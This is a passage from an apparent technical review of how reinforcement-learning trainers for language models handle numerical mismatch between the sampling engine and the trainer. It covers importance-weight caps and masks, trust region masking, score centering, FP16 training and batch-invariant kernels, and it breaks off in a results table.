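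Zheng and colleagues suggest that s tolerates numerical differences well enough for the trainer to use the sampler's logged probabilities, which would save the extra pass for p_old. Their published clipping limits are too narrow for this. Because the sampler draws the tokens, the average of log(p/q) is minus the KL divergence from q to p. Ma and colleagues measured a divergence of about 0.0015 per token on Qwen3-30B-A3B, so a typical s would be about 0.9985 before any update. This is below the lower limit of 0.9997, so the clip would drop most long wrong answers while keeping the correct ones.

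### Averages as filters

A developer can also use the geometric mean only to reject responses, rather than to weight them. *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025) describes this *geometric masking* in verl. If the geometric mean of a response's ratios falls outside an allowed range, the trainer removes all of that response's tokens from the loss. The remaining responses can have capped token weights or no importance weights.

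The geometric mean can miss serious mismatches, because ratios above and below one cancel and a single extreme token has little effect on the mean of a long response. verl therefore offers other statistics. One is the average of r − 1 − log r, which is zero when r is one and positive otherwise, and its expected value is the KL divergence. Another is the largest value of ½(log r)², which is the same for ratios of 6 and 1/6.

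| Statistic | Five-token example | 1,000 tokens, one ratio of 6.0 and the rest 1.0 | 1,000 tokens, half at 1.1 and half at 1/1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 1.43 | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| Average of r − 1 − log r | 0.64 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Largest ½(log r)² | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.005 |

The geometric mean is the same for the last response as for one on which the programs agree perfectly. The average of r − 1 − log r differs between those two, but it is low for the response with one badly mismatched token. The maximum is high for that response, but using it as the test rejects long responses more often, since every extra token is another chance to exceed the threshold.

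### Discarding only wrong answers

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a mask that applies only to responses with a negative advantage. The trainer drops such a response if

(1/T) Σ log(q/p) > δ.

The test compares q with the current p, so it covers both engine mismatch and policy lag. The condition holds when the geometric mean of p/q is below exp(−δ). This condition has the same form as the lower half of GSPO's clip, with q in place of p_old.

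The mask keeps every correct answer, and any wrong answer to which the trainer assigns a higher probability than the sampler did. The five-token response would stay even if it were wrong, because its geometric mean is 1.43. If it were wrong and its fourth ratio were 1/6 instead of 6, the mean would be 0.70, and any δ below 0.36 would remove the response.

DeepSeek explains the asymmetry by saying that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while wrong answers far from its current distribution can mislead or destabilise it. A more concrete reason is that the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This derivative shrinks as training makes a token more likely, so the updates to its logit fade, but it approaches one as training makes a token less likely, so training keeps lowering the logit even after the trainer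 has almost stopped producing the token. Penalising the token further teaches the model little, and the probability it loses goes to other tokens, whether or not they are better.

In wrong answers, PPO's clip already stops the gradient of tokens whose ratios have fallen below 1 − ε. The mask also removes the rest of the response.

Dropping only wrong answers introduces a bias. If two of eight responses are correct, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 and the eight advantages sum to zero. Masking two wrong answers raises the sum to 0.5, so the update on balance makes the sampler's text more likely.

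DeepSeek reports that the mask stabilised some training runs, but gives no training curves for it. Its training also reused the sampler's expert choices, so the report does not separate the effects of the two techniques. Other experiments give stronger support for the asymmetry. Qi and colleagues traced a collapse to tokens in wrong answers that had become much less likely in the trainer. At a sequence ratio of 0.5, VESPO gives a correct response a weight of 1.12 and a wrong one a weight of 0.34. Shen and colleagues found that using the constants for correct answers on all responses made training unstable, and that using the constants for wrong answers on all responses slowed learning.

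### Trust Region Masking

Li and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds for discarding whole responses. Their method, Trust Region Masking (TRM), drops any response that contains a prefix where the sampler and the trainer differ too much. A *trust region* is the range of changes within which an approximate objective remains reliable.

The approximation in question is the token-level objective

L = E_q[A Σ r_t].

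With the sampler's mean reward as the baseline, L approximates how much higher the trainer's expected reward is than the sampler's, and is zero when the two distributions agree. The error is the true difference minus L. If the error's absolute value is at most B, the trainer's expected reward is higher than the sampler's whenever L > B.

To bound the error, let g_t be the expected change in reward when p chooses token t instead of q and the sampler writes the rest. The true improvement is the sum over t of the average of g_t over the trainer's prefixes, while L averages over the sampler's prefixes. Let D again be the largest total variation distance at any prefix. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, |g_t| is at most 2D, and the two distributions of prefixes differ by at most (t − 1)D. The error at position t is therefore at most 4(t − 1)D². Summing over the T tokens of the response gives 2T(T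 − 1)D², the bound that Qi and colleagues also prove.

By Pinsker's inequality, D² is at most K/2, where K is the largest KL divergence at any prefix. This gives the classical bound T(T − 1)K, which is 1,677 for T = 4,096 tokens and K = 10⁻⁴.

They tighten the bound by applying Pinsker's inequality to the whole prefix. KL divergences add up over tokens, so the prefix distributions differ by at most √((t − 1)K/2), which grows much more slowly than (t − 1)D. Two other bounds assume the mismatch is also small over the whole response. In the table, S is the total expected KL divergence over a response, and V is the total variation distance between the two distributions of whole responses.

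| Bound on the error | Additional assumptions | Value at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| T(T − 1)K | none | 1,677 |
| (4/3)T^(3/2)K | none | 35.0 |
| 2T√(KS) | S = 0.01 | 8.2 |
| 4TDV | D = 0.005, V = 0.05 | 4.1 |

All these bounds depend on the worst prefix, so Li and colleagues conclude that one badly mismatched token compromises the whole response. TRM works as follows:

1. The sampler stores its full next-token distribution at every position.
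2. The trainer computes its own distributions and the exact KL divergence at each position.
3. If the largest divergence in a response exceeds a threshold δ, the trainer drops the response.
4. The remaining responses keep their token ratios as weights, and the trainer divides by the original batch size.

A variant tests the average divergence, and a combined version uses both tests. The full distributions need no extra computation, but they take up a lot of storage. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 16 bits per entry, a 4,096-token response needs more than a gigabyte. A system that stores only the sampled token's probability can use statistics like those in verl, but the theory then no longer applies.

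TRM does not limit individual token ratios. In the five-token example, the fourth token has a divergence of about 0.033 if the other tokens in the vocabulary keep the same relative probabilities under both policies. With a threshold of 0.05, the response passes and the fourth token keeps its full weight of 6.0.

Li and colleagues tested TRM by training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with vLLM and FSDP. They tracked the gap between the two programs' average log-probabilities for each response. PPO clipping widened this gap and lowered the AIME 2025 score compared with token weighting. TRM kept training stable with a threshold of either 0.05 on the largest divergence or 0.001 on the average. When they doubled the thresholds, neither test alone kept training stable, but the two together did. The experiments do not compare TRM with a token mask such as IcePop, so they don't show whether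 it is better to drop a whole response or only its worst tokens.

### Testing the guarantee

Li and colleagues call the classical value of 1,677 vacuous because the reward cannot exceed one. The values of 8.2 and 4.1 are vacuous for the same reason, although Li and colleagues emphasise that 4.1 is 409 times smaller than the classical value. They also derive a bound from the average mismatch at each position, which is tighter when the mismatch is uneven, but they give no value below one. At K = 10⁻⁴, the bound (4/3)T^(3/2)K falls below one only for responses shorter than about 380 tokens.

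The assumptions behind the smaller numbers are also optimistic. A total divergence of 0.01 over 4,096 tokens averages 0.0000024 per token, while Ma and colleagues measured 0.00064 on the dense model Qwen3-8B. With V = 0.05, the two expected rewards can differ by at most 0.05, but the guarantee would require L to predict an improvement of more than 4.1. In the experiments, the threshold on the largest divergence was 500 times the value of K in the table. Using that threshold as K in the bound that gave 8.2 raises the result to 183.

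Li and colleagues reject token masking because it leaves p and q unchanged, so the largest divergence between them stays the same whichever tokens enter the loss. They acknowledge that dropping whole responses does not change p or q either. The bound holds only if every reachable prefix meets the threshold, in which case the mask removes nothing. If some prefix does not meet it, even a very low rejection rate can change the objective substantially, because the rejected responses may have very large ratios.

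They see two remaining uses for the mask. The rejection rate tests whether the threshold holds everywhere, and removing responses with large ratios makes the gradient less noisy. They recommend keeping more than 70% of responses, but by their own reasoning a single rejection shows that the threshold does not hold everywhere. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer dropping responses to dropping tokens, so the case for TRM depends on the experiments.

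Passing the test on every sampled response does not establish the guarantee either. Li and colleagues prove that a small average divergence does not limit the largest one. Their proof uses a prefix that the sampler almost never reaches, which will probably be missing from any batch. Their main theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the threshold holds at every reachable prefix.

An appendix gives a guarantee without that assumption. The improvement is at least

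L_masked − B_kept − ρ − V,

where L_masked is the token-level objective over the kept responses, B_kept limits its error and ρ is the rejection rate. At an acceptance rate of 70%, the rejected responses alone subtract 0.3 from the guaranteed improvement. One way to calculate B_kept is to keep only responses whose token ratios all lie within a narrow range, but the result grows exponentially with length. Even if every ratio is within 0.1% of one, it is about 55 at 4,096 tokens. Li and colleagues consider this exponential growth largely unavoidable.

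TRM also favours short responses. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, independently of the others, the mask keeps 90% of responses at 1,000 tokens, 66% at 4,096 and 4% at 32,768. Li and colleagues propose length-neutral versions, the simplest of which drops a response when its average |r − 1| exceeds a threshold between 0.03 and 0.10. But a single ratio of 6.0 in a 1,000-token response raises this average by only 0.005, so this version would usually miss the kind of outlier the maximum is designed to catch.

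## The case for subtracting the bias instead of reweighting

Truncation, masking and whole-response filters all change how much each sample counts. Marek and Ryabinin leave every weight at one and subtract a correction from the gradient instead. In September 2026 they argued that one part of the mismatched update causes most collapses, and that the trainer can compute and remove this part without an importance ratio.

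### Drift and signal

Take a single prefix, and average over the next token and everything the sampler writes after it. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus a covariance, so the expected update at that prefix is

E_q[R ∇log p] = E_q[R] · m + Cov_q(R, ∇log p), with m = E_q[∇log p].

The vector m is the mean score at the prefix. The term E_q[R] · m is the *drift*, which depends on the rewards only through their mean. The covariance is the *signal*, because only this term depends on which tokens lead to higher rewards.

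Both m and the drift are zero with the trainer's own data. With the sampler's data, m is generally not zero, so the weights change even if every response earns a reward of 1 and there is nothing to learn.

When the mean reward is positive, the drift raises the logits of tokens that are more probable in the sampler than in the trainer, and lowers the rest. The derivative of a sampled token's log-probability with respect to the logit of token v is 1 − p(v) if v is the sampled token and −p(v) otherwise. Averaged over the sampler's draws, this is q(v) − p(v). The fourth token in the five-token example has a probability of 1% in the sampler and 6% in the trainer, so the drift lowers its logit by 0.05 times the product of the mean reward and the learning rate.

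Supervised training on the sampler's text would push the logits in the same direction, which is why Marek and Ryabinin describe drift as distillation towards the sampler. Li and colleagues describe the same drift as a gradient step on the KL divergence from q to p, with the mean advantage as the step size. When the mean advantage is negative, the step pushes the trainer away from the sampler.

### Why the bias compounds

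Distillation is usually stable, even when the teacher is a completely different model, because a fixed teacher gives the student a fixed target to converge to. In reinforcement learning, the sampler is a slightly inaccurate copy of the trainer, and the system keeps replacing it with a new copy, so the trainer has no such fixed target.

Suppose the trainer gives a token a probability of 50%, and rounding makes the sampler give it 48%. With a fixed sampler and constant positive rewards, the trainer moves to 48% and stays there. If the system then copies the trainer's weights to the sampler, and rounding shifts the log-odds by the same amount again, the sampler's probability falls to 46% and the trainer moves to match it. After 25 such rounds the token has a probability of about 12%, even though every token earned the same reward. Real errors are less regular, but any error that keeps its direction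 from one copy to the next will accumulate.

### Baselines and bounded weights

Subtracting the group's mean reward makes the advantages of a prompt's responses sum to zero, but they may not average zero at each prefix. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, giving advantages of 0.75 for correct responses and −0.25 for the rest. Four responses, including both correct ones, begin with one approach, and the other four begin with another. The average advantage is 0.25 after the first approach and −0.25 after the second. The drift therefore pulls the trainer towards the sampler after the first approach and away from the sampler after the second, whether or not the tokens affect the answer. It vanishes only at the first token, where all eight responses share a prefix.

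A baseline equal to the expected reward at each prefix would cancel the drift. A perfect critic could supply that baseline, but GRPO and its successors dropped the critic.

Exact token ratios also cancel the drift, because the weighted score averages zero at every prefix. A cap C changes this average to

Σ min(p, Cq) ∇log p = −Σ max(p − Cq, 0) ∇log p,

so drift returns wherever a token's ratio exceeds the cap. The table shows the average push on the logit of the fourth token per unit of mean reward, assuming that engine mismatch caused its ratio and that all other tokens at that position are within the limits.

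| Weight | Average push on the logit |
|---|---|
| None | −0.050 |
| Exact token ratio | 0 |
| TIS, cap of 2 | −0.038 |
| IcePop, 0.5 to 5 | −0.056 |

At this position, masking leaves slightly more drift on the token than no correction does. But both rules remove the drift completely wherever no ratio crosses a limit, while an uncorrected update has some drift wherever the two programs differ. The case against bounded weights therefore depends on how often ratios cross the limits, which they do more often as the mismatch grows.

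### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin's method, *score centering*, subtracts the mean score at each prefix from the score of the sampled token:

A · (∇log p(y) − m).

The centred score averages zero under the sampler, so the drift disappears at every prefix and only the covariance remains. When the two distributions match, m is zero and the correction has no effect. The correction depends on the prefix but not on the token drawn there, so a rare token cannot produce a very large weight.

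Subtracting q(v) − p(v) from the gradient with respect to the logits leaves 1 − q(v) for the sampled token and −q(v) for every other token, so the trainer's logits receive the update that the sampler's probabilities imply. Suppose a token in a wrong answer had a probability of 90% in the sampler but has 10% in the trainer. The uncorrected update penalises its logit in proportion to 0.9, and the centred update in proportion to 0.1. Qi and colleagues traced a collapse to tokens of this kind, so centring may help partly by reducing these penalties.

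Computing m exactly requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary. Qwen3's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, which takes 608 kilobytes per position at 32-bit precision, or about 20 terabytes for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin therefore store only the sampler's 128 most likely tokens, a set H, and borrow the shape of the remaining distribution from the trainer. They scale that tail by

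ρ = (1 − Σ_H q) / (1 − Σ_H p),

so that the probabilities sum to one. Because Σ p ∇log p is zero over the whole vocabulary, the tail's contribution equals −ρ Σ_H p ∇log p, and the mean score becomes a sum over 128 tokens:

m ≈ Σ_H (q − ρp) ∇log p.

With this approximation, run times were within 1% of the baselines'. The 128 tokens covered more than 99.9% of the sampler's probability on average in all but the most heavily quantised setting, where they covered 99.45%. Runs that stored 128 or even 32 tokens trained as well as runs that stored the full vocabulary in every setting tested.

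Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) later reported conflicting results in *Regularized Score Centering*. They estimated the mean score from extra tokens drawn at random from q at each prefix, which requires no additional responses. This estimate is noisy but has no systematic error. It gave a higher final score than the 128-token approximation in every comparison, both on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and on mathematics with Qwen3-32B. The mathematics runs allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens, against 1,024 in Marek and Ryabinin's largest experiment, and refreshed the sampler every 64 updates. A small but consistent error in the tail would itself cause some drift, which would have more time to build up in such runs. But each mathematics result comes from a single run, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

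Centering also works with token weights. If w is the weight after any cap or mask, the update is

A · (w ∇log p(y) − E_q[w ∇log p]).

This subtracts any drift that remains because w is limited. With exact ratios there is no drift, so the subtracted term is zero.

### What token and sequence weights optimise

Han and Hu (October 2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that training with exact sequence weights optimizes the trainer's expected reward, while training with exact token weights optimizes the token-level objective, in which the sampler still generates the text before and after each token.

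A small enough step on the token-level objective is guaranteed to improve on the sampler, but not necessarily on the trainer. If the sampler solves 50% of problems and the trainer solves 55%, an update that produces a model solving 52% meets the guarantee but makes the trainer worse.

Han and Hu also address the bias that a constant reward adds once a system caps or masks the weights. Their remedy is to estimate the covariance between the reward and the weighted score, which does not change when every reward rises by the same amount. For sequence weights, the group mean is then sufficient. The centred rewards sum to zero within the group, so subtracting one fixed vector from every response's weighted score has no effect. For token weights, the mean weighted score depends on the prefix and so differs between responses. It does not cancel, and the expected update contains the extra term

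Cov_q(R, sum of the mean weighted scores along the response).

This formalizes Marek and Ryabinin's point about group means. Han and Hu recommend score centering with bounded token weights and advise against it with sequence weights.

Their advice on sequence weights could be misread, because the two results have different targets. If every weight is one, token weighting and sequence weighting produce the same update. That update is unbiased relative to the sequence-level covariance, but relative to the token-level covariance it contains the extra term, which is the drift that Marek and Ryabinin blame for collapse. Han and Hu show that subtracting a single vector from whole responses is pointless, but they do not show that a group mean removes the drift at individual prefixes when the sequence weights are truncated.

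Centering also makes any constant baseline unbiased, so it can work with one response per prompt instead of a group. Whether this reduces noise depends on the baseline. Han and Hu expect the best baseline to lie above the mean reward, because longer responses have larger scores and tend to earn higher rewards. The best baseline also differs from prompt to prompt, so estimating it would still require several responses per prompt. Their analysis is mathematical and includes no training runs.

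### Reward modes and artificial noise

Marek and Ryabinin looked for the source of the instability by comparing reinforcement learning with supervised training, which tolerates text from a different model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown with a sampler whose weights they had slightly perturbed. They never refreshed the sampler in the offline runs and refreshed it after every step in the online runs. They tested both setups with three reward schemes: 1 and 0, 0 and −1, and rewards centred on the group mean.

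Offline training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. Online training was least stable with those rewards and most stable with group-centered ones. The known explanation for the offline failures is that a log-probability has no lower limit, so repeated penalties on fixed text can push it down indefinitely. The online result fits the drift account. At a success rate of 80%, the mean reward is 0.8 with rewards of 1 and 0 and −0.2 with rewards of 0 and −1, so the drift is four times as strong in the first case. Group centering reduces the drift further but doesn't remove it.

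Marek and Ryabinin next compared corrections on Qwen3-0.6B. They drew a random offset once, added it to the sampler's weights throughout training, and repeated this at three noise levels. DPPO collapsed at about step 160 at the lowest level, step 80 at the middle level and step 20 at the highest. TIS was stable at the lowest level but collapsed at about step 180 at the middle level and step 40 at the highest. At the highest level, only runs with score centering were stable, whether it was used alone or with TIS or a token mask.

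A fixed offset is the ideal case for a theory about errors that keep their direction, so the experiment favours centering more than ordinary rounding errors might. It still isolates the mechanism well, because the centred and uncorrected updates differ only in the subtracted term.

### Quantised and stale samplers

More realistic runs used the same small model, but the sampler stored its weights, activations and cache as 8-bit integers while the trainer used bf16. The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, so rounding it affects every later prediction. Score centering again did best, alone or in combination, while PPO and DAPO collapsed.

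The ranking of the methods changed when the sampler had full precision but received new weights only every 64 steps. PPO and DAPO did not collapse, and centering combined with TIS or a mask clearly beat centering alone. Li and colleagues later found that results in shorter runs similarly depended on the source of the mismatch.

Marek and Ryabinin attribute the weaker result to the covariance, which is still computed under the sampler when rewards are centered. The expected centered push on the logit of token v is q(v), the sampler's probability of v, times the difference between the expected reward after v and the average reward at the prefix. It does not depend on the trainer's probability of v. Suppose the sampler chooses evenly between one token that always leads to a correct answer and one that never does. The push on the good token's logit is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and it stays at 0.25 after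 the trainer's probability for that token has reached 99%. With exact token ratios it would have fallen to 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. With a stale sampler, centering therefore keeps raising the good token's logit long after the trainer gives that token a high probability. Adding a token weight restores most of the slowdown, and Marek and Ryabinin recommend the combination whenever the trainer can move far between refreshes.

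The larger experiments trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics problems with three levels of sampler quantisation. With an FP8 sampler, even the uncorrected policy gradient was stable for 800 steps and reached 58% accuracy. With a 4-bit floating-point cache, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps and a token mask failed late in training, while score centering reached 52% and TIS 51%. With an 8-bit integer sampler and a 4-bit integer cache, centering reached 30% and TIS 12%, and every other method ended below 5%.

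Centering and TIS can be told apart only in the harshest of these settings, where centering had four runs, TIS had three, and most other methods had one. The percentages also measure how well the sampler's own responses scored on training problems, so part of the fall from 58% to 30% may come from the sampler answering badly rather than from the trainer learning less.

The baselines were also not set up to perform their best. Marek and Ryabinin used default limits without tuning and applied every rule to the ratio p/q. This especially disadvantages GSPO, because its published range is too narrow for engine mismatch. GSPO, PPO and DAPO failed under quantisation, which shows that these clips do not correct numerical error, but the experiments did not test the full training recipes that the clips come from.

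### Does a mild mismatch accumulate?

Marek and Ryabinin say they struggled to find natural settings in which the best methods differed within a few GPU-hours. They made the mismatch severe as a stand-in for longer training under a milder one. This substitution is valid only if small errors accumulate over a long run.

Marek and Ryabinin support their claim by reconciling two reports that seem to conflict. *FP8-RL* describes stable training with an 8-bit sampler and token-level TIS. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which covers a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, describes runs that diverged because of small numerical differences. In their reading, drift was building up in both cases, but the MAI-Thinking-1 training was longer and so had more time to diverge.

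One run in *FP8-RL* crashed, and its details support slow accumulation better than this summary of the paper does. The run used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with a bf16 trainer, an FP8 sampler, TIS capped at 2 and responses of up to 20,000 tokens. The KL divergence between the trainer and the sampler rose gradually, then jumped above 5 at around step 700, while accuracy and response length fell. The divergence stayed level in the dense Qwen3-8B-Base. *FP8-RL* attributes the growth to inconsistent expert choices that build up during training, an explanation that does not require drift.

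Microsoft AI also reports that small discrepancies between inference and training sometimes accumulated until a run diverged. The weights could be damaged many steps before performance fell, so restarting from an earlier checkpoint often failed. The engineers instead fine-tuned a model from before reinforcement learning on responses collected during the run, and resumed from there. This worked, as one would expect if copying a moving sampler does harm that copying a fixed set of responses does not.

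But Marek and Ryabinin overstate what these runs show about mild mismatch. They say the runs diverged despite bf16 sampling and efforts to minimise the gap, whereas Microsoft AI places the divergences early in development, before it took steps to reduce the numerical gap, and reports that collapses forced restarts less often as the system improved. Its training was also asynchronous, with responses up to 40 gradient steps old and up to 128,000 tokens long, so policy lag may have contributed. Slowly accumulating drift is a plausible explanation for the divergences in both reports, but neither team measured drift or tested whether removing it would have kept a run from diverging.

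### Longer responses and tasks with tools

The original experiments used short responses, at most 512 tokens for the small model and 1,024 for the large one, so they didn't show whether centering works at realistic lengths. Bai and colleagues trained the dense model Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with responses of up to 16,384 tokens, an FP8 sampler and a refresh every 64 updates. Centering sustained learning both with and without TIS.

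Centering did much worse on tasks where the model acts in an environment. In these tasks, an action changes which situations come next, and its value depends on what the model does in them. Centering scores each action by what the sampler would do afterwards, which can be inaccurate once the trainer has learned to act differently.

Bai and colleagues add a penalty on the KL divergence from p to q, which discourages the trainer from moving far from the sampler. The table compares this method, regularised score centering (RSC), with the alternatives. The first four rows are averages over three runs, and the two rows for software engineering are single runs at different learning rates. Scores are percentages except for Crafter, which has its own scale.

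| Task | TIS | Decoupled PPO | Centering | Centering + TIS | RSC + TIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.0 | 74.8 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 74.8 |
| AppWorld (using apps) | 0.0 | 9.4 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 14.0 |
| BabyAI (navigation) | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 18.1 |
| Crafter (survival game) | 0.6 | 9.3 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 14.2 |
| Software engineering, lower rate | 52.3 | not tested | 58.5 | 59.1 | 54.8 |
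| Software engineering, higher rate | 51.5 | not tested | 21.1 | 36.0 | 54.5 |

Centering combined with TIS beat TIS alone on the first four tasks, but decoupled PPO beat the combination on three of them. In software engineering, doubling the learning rate lowered performance by 37 points with centering and by less than one point with TIS. Removing the drift is evidently not enough when the trainer moves quickly away from the data.

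The KL penalty also pulls the trainer towards the sampler, but it behaves differently from the drift that centering removes. The drift is proportional to the mean advantage and pushes the trainer away after a mistake, whereas the penalty always pulls the trainer closer, and more strongly as the two distributions separate. By Marek and Ryabinin's own argument, a constant pull towards a sampler with a persistent rounding error should accumulate too. In the first four tasks the penalty's coefficient was only 0.01, and RSC with TIS learned well despite an 8-bit sampler, so any such effect was small over the length of those runs.

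## The case for removing the mismatch at its source

Reweighting, masking and centering adjust the update for the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer but do not remove it. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* argues that such corrections patch a numerical fault that engineers could repair directly. Some of them need an extra forward pass to recompute p_old, which is about a quarter of the trainer's computation if a backward pass takes twice as much as a forward one. Bypass avoids this pass, but a corrected update still optimises the trainer's distribution, p, while users get their answers from an inference engine, whose distribution is q. The best weights for p may not be the best for q, and reweighting towards p does not remove this difference at deployment.

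### FP16 instead of bf16

A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its range, and a mantissa, which holds its significant digits. The bf16 and older FP16 formats both use one bit for the sign, but they divide the other 15 differently between the exponent and the mantissa.

| | bf16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent bits | 8 | 5 |
| Mantissa bits | 7 | 10 |
| Next number above 1 | 1.0078 | 1.00098 |
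| Largest number | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 66,000 |
| Smallest number at full precision | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

FP16 has three more mantissa bits than bf16, so its rounding errors are eight times smaller. In bf16, (1 + 1) + 256 gives 258, but 1 + (1 + 256) gives 256 because the format cannot represent 257. In FP16, both orders give 258. Two programs that add the same numbers in different orders therefore get much closer results in FP16.

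FP16's drawback is its narrow range. A gradient of 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero, so the trainer multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing gradients, then divides them by the same factor before updating the weights. With a factor of 1,024, the gradient becomes about 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can represent. Standard software adjusts the factor automatically, but all the GPUs have to check together for overflow before each update. Bf16 needs no such scaling, which is why it became the default for pretraining. By the time reinforcement learning starts, pretraining has settled the range of the model's weights, so bf16's wider range matters less than its rounding errors.

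In a test without any training, switching a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to FP16 made the mismatch between the two programs' log-probabilities for whole responses about 24 times smaller. The model answered competition problems about equally well in either format.

The training runs used the same model and 1,460 problems that it initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time, a test that Qi and colleagues later used for DPPO. The runs used each batch for four updates. The team ran the comparison in two training libraries, verl and Oat.

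| Format and method | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| bf16, GRPO | 73% in verl, 84% in Oat | collapsed early |
| bf16, GRPO with token-level TIS | 82% in verl, 88% in Oat | collapsed later |
| bf16, GRPO with a masked sequence weight | 95% | stable but slow |
| FP16, policy gradient with the exact sequence weight | 99% | stable |

With so little mismatch, even the exact sequence weight was usable within a context of 8,000 tokens. The choice of algorithm hardly mattered in FP16, presumably because little mismatch was left to correct. In other bf16 runs, GRPO became unstable after about 150 steps on a 3-billion-parameter model derived from Llama, and TIS collapsed after about 600 steps when training used LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. Both runs continued without collapsing in FP16.

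These results probably overstate the benefit of FP16, because the main comparison ran on A100 GPUs. Liu and colleagues found far higher KL divergences between sampler and trainer on the A100 than on the H20 or L20, so FP16 had more mismatch to remove there than it would on many other systems. Very large models may also overflow FP16's range, a problem the team acknowledges but considers solvable.

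Raising only the sampler's precision can also work. A bf16 trainer with a 32-bit sampler was stable, but sampling took nearly three times as long.

### Why batch size changes the sum

Higher precision makes the effect of a different order of addition smaller. A more thorough repair fixes the order itself.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that inference engines give varying results in ordinary text generation because the number of rows the GPU processes together varies. The result for one row changes when the GPU processes that row alone instead of with 2,047 others. Many engineers had attributed the variation to GPU cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time.

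A kernel divides its work according to how much there is. In a large batch, each core can take one request and add up its numbers from beginning to end. In a small batch, many cores would otherwise be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds their subtotals. That changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

A *batch-invariant* kernel adds each request's numbers in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. The hardest case is attention, the operation that combines information from all earlier tokens. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four blocks of 250 to occupy four cores, or into two blocks of 500 to occupy two. The invariant kernel fixes the block size instead of the number of blocks, so it always splits those 1,000 tokens into three blocks of 256 and one of 232. The invariant kernel must also give the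 same result whether the engine processes one new token at a time, as a sampler does, or a whole text at once, as a trainer does.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the same question 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token. There were 80 different answers with ordinary kernels, but all 1,000 were identical with batch-invariant ones. The batch-invariant kernels were slower, though. Serving 1,000 requests with Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds with the faster of two lightly optimised versions, compared with 26 seconds with standard vLLM.

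### Engines that agree to the last bit

A sampler that always reproduces its own results can still compute different probabilities from the trainer. Zhang, Ding and colleagues list other causes of this mismatch, including a different number of GPUs sharing the model, different kernels for the same function, and different GPU generations. *Bitwise consistency* means that p_old and q are identical to the last bit, which requires engineers to align everything that affects rounding.

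Thinking Machines Lab did this in an experiment on mathematics problems with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. In the run that neither removed the mismatch nor corrected for it, the reward collapsed and the KL divergence spiked around step 318. The bitwise-consistent run had a divergence of exactly zero and trained smoothly. A run that kept the mismatch but added importance weights also trained smoothly, with a divergence of about 0.001. The experiment is good evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse, but it doesn't show that removing the mismatch is better than correcting for it.

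For the first open implementation, engineers from vLLM and TorchTitan, PyTorch's training framework, compared every kernel in the forward pass, copied vLLM's versions into the trainer and wrote matching backward passes. According to vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, the aligned run on Qwen3-1.7B reached a higher reward within 100 steps than one with different kernels, but was 2.4 times slower. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) reports that compilation and other optimisations later cut generation from 262 seconds to 5.4 and training from 157 seconds to 17.1. Those figures compare the code with its own earlier version, so they do not show how much matching the kernels still slows a run.

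DeepSeek designed its kernels from the start to produce matching results. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the company's next model series, describes two attention kernels. One keeps each sequence on a single processor, and the other spreads it over several when processors would otherwise be idle. Both add numbers in the same order, so the engine can switch between them without changing the result. DeepSeek calls the overhead negligible but doesn't report a measured slowdown for these kernels or a training run without them.

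*Detent* (Xin, Feng et al., 2026) measured the slowdown from the deterministic modes now available in vLLM and SGLang, which use one conservative kernel for each operation and take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the batch affects the result only because the engine uses its size to choose among them. Their method finds the smallest set of values that makes this choice independent of the batch, fixes them before deployment, and keeps the fast kernels. Serving then takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings.

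Xin and colleagues also repeated the bf16 recipe from the FP16 comparison, using a trainer that ran Detent's kernels and reproduced every logged probability exactly. GRPO collapsed with the standard engine and stayed stable with Detent, although both runs used bf16. So in this setting, bf16's coarse rounding did not make training collapse as long as the trainer and the engine rounded in the same way.

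Large mixture-of-experts models need more alignment between the generation and training programs. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) describes a system for the SkyRL training library that, like ByteDance's VeXact, aims for zero mismatch between the two. Both programs must follow a single list of every choice that affects rounding, and the system runs only configurations that engineers have verified. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, generation took 31% longer and a full training step took 25% longer.

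Part of the slowdown comes from the model's linear-attention layers, which summarise earlier text in a running state instead of looking back at every token. Trainers normally compute this state in parallel over chunks of text, while samplers update it one token at a time, and the two methods round differently. Using the token-by-token method in both makes the trainer 4.4 times slower on such a layer. IsoExec first computes the state at the start of every chunk, then runs the token-by-token method on all the chunks in parallel, which takes 1.4 times as long as the trainer's usual method.

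| System | Model | Relative time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B | 1.6 | generation |
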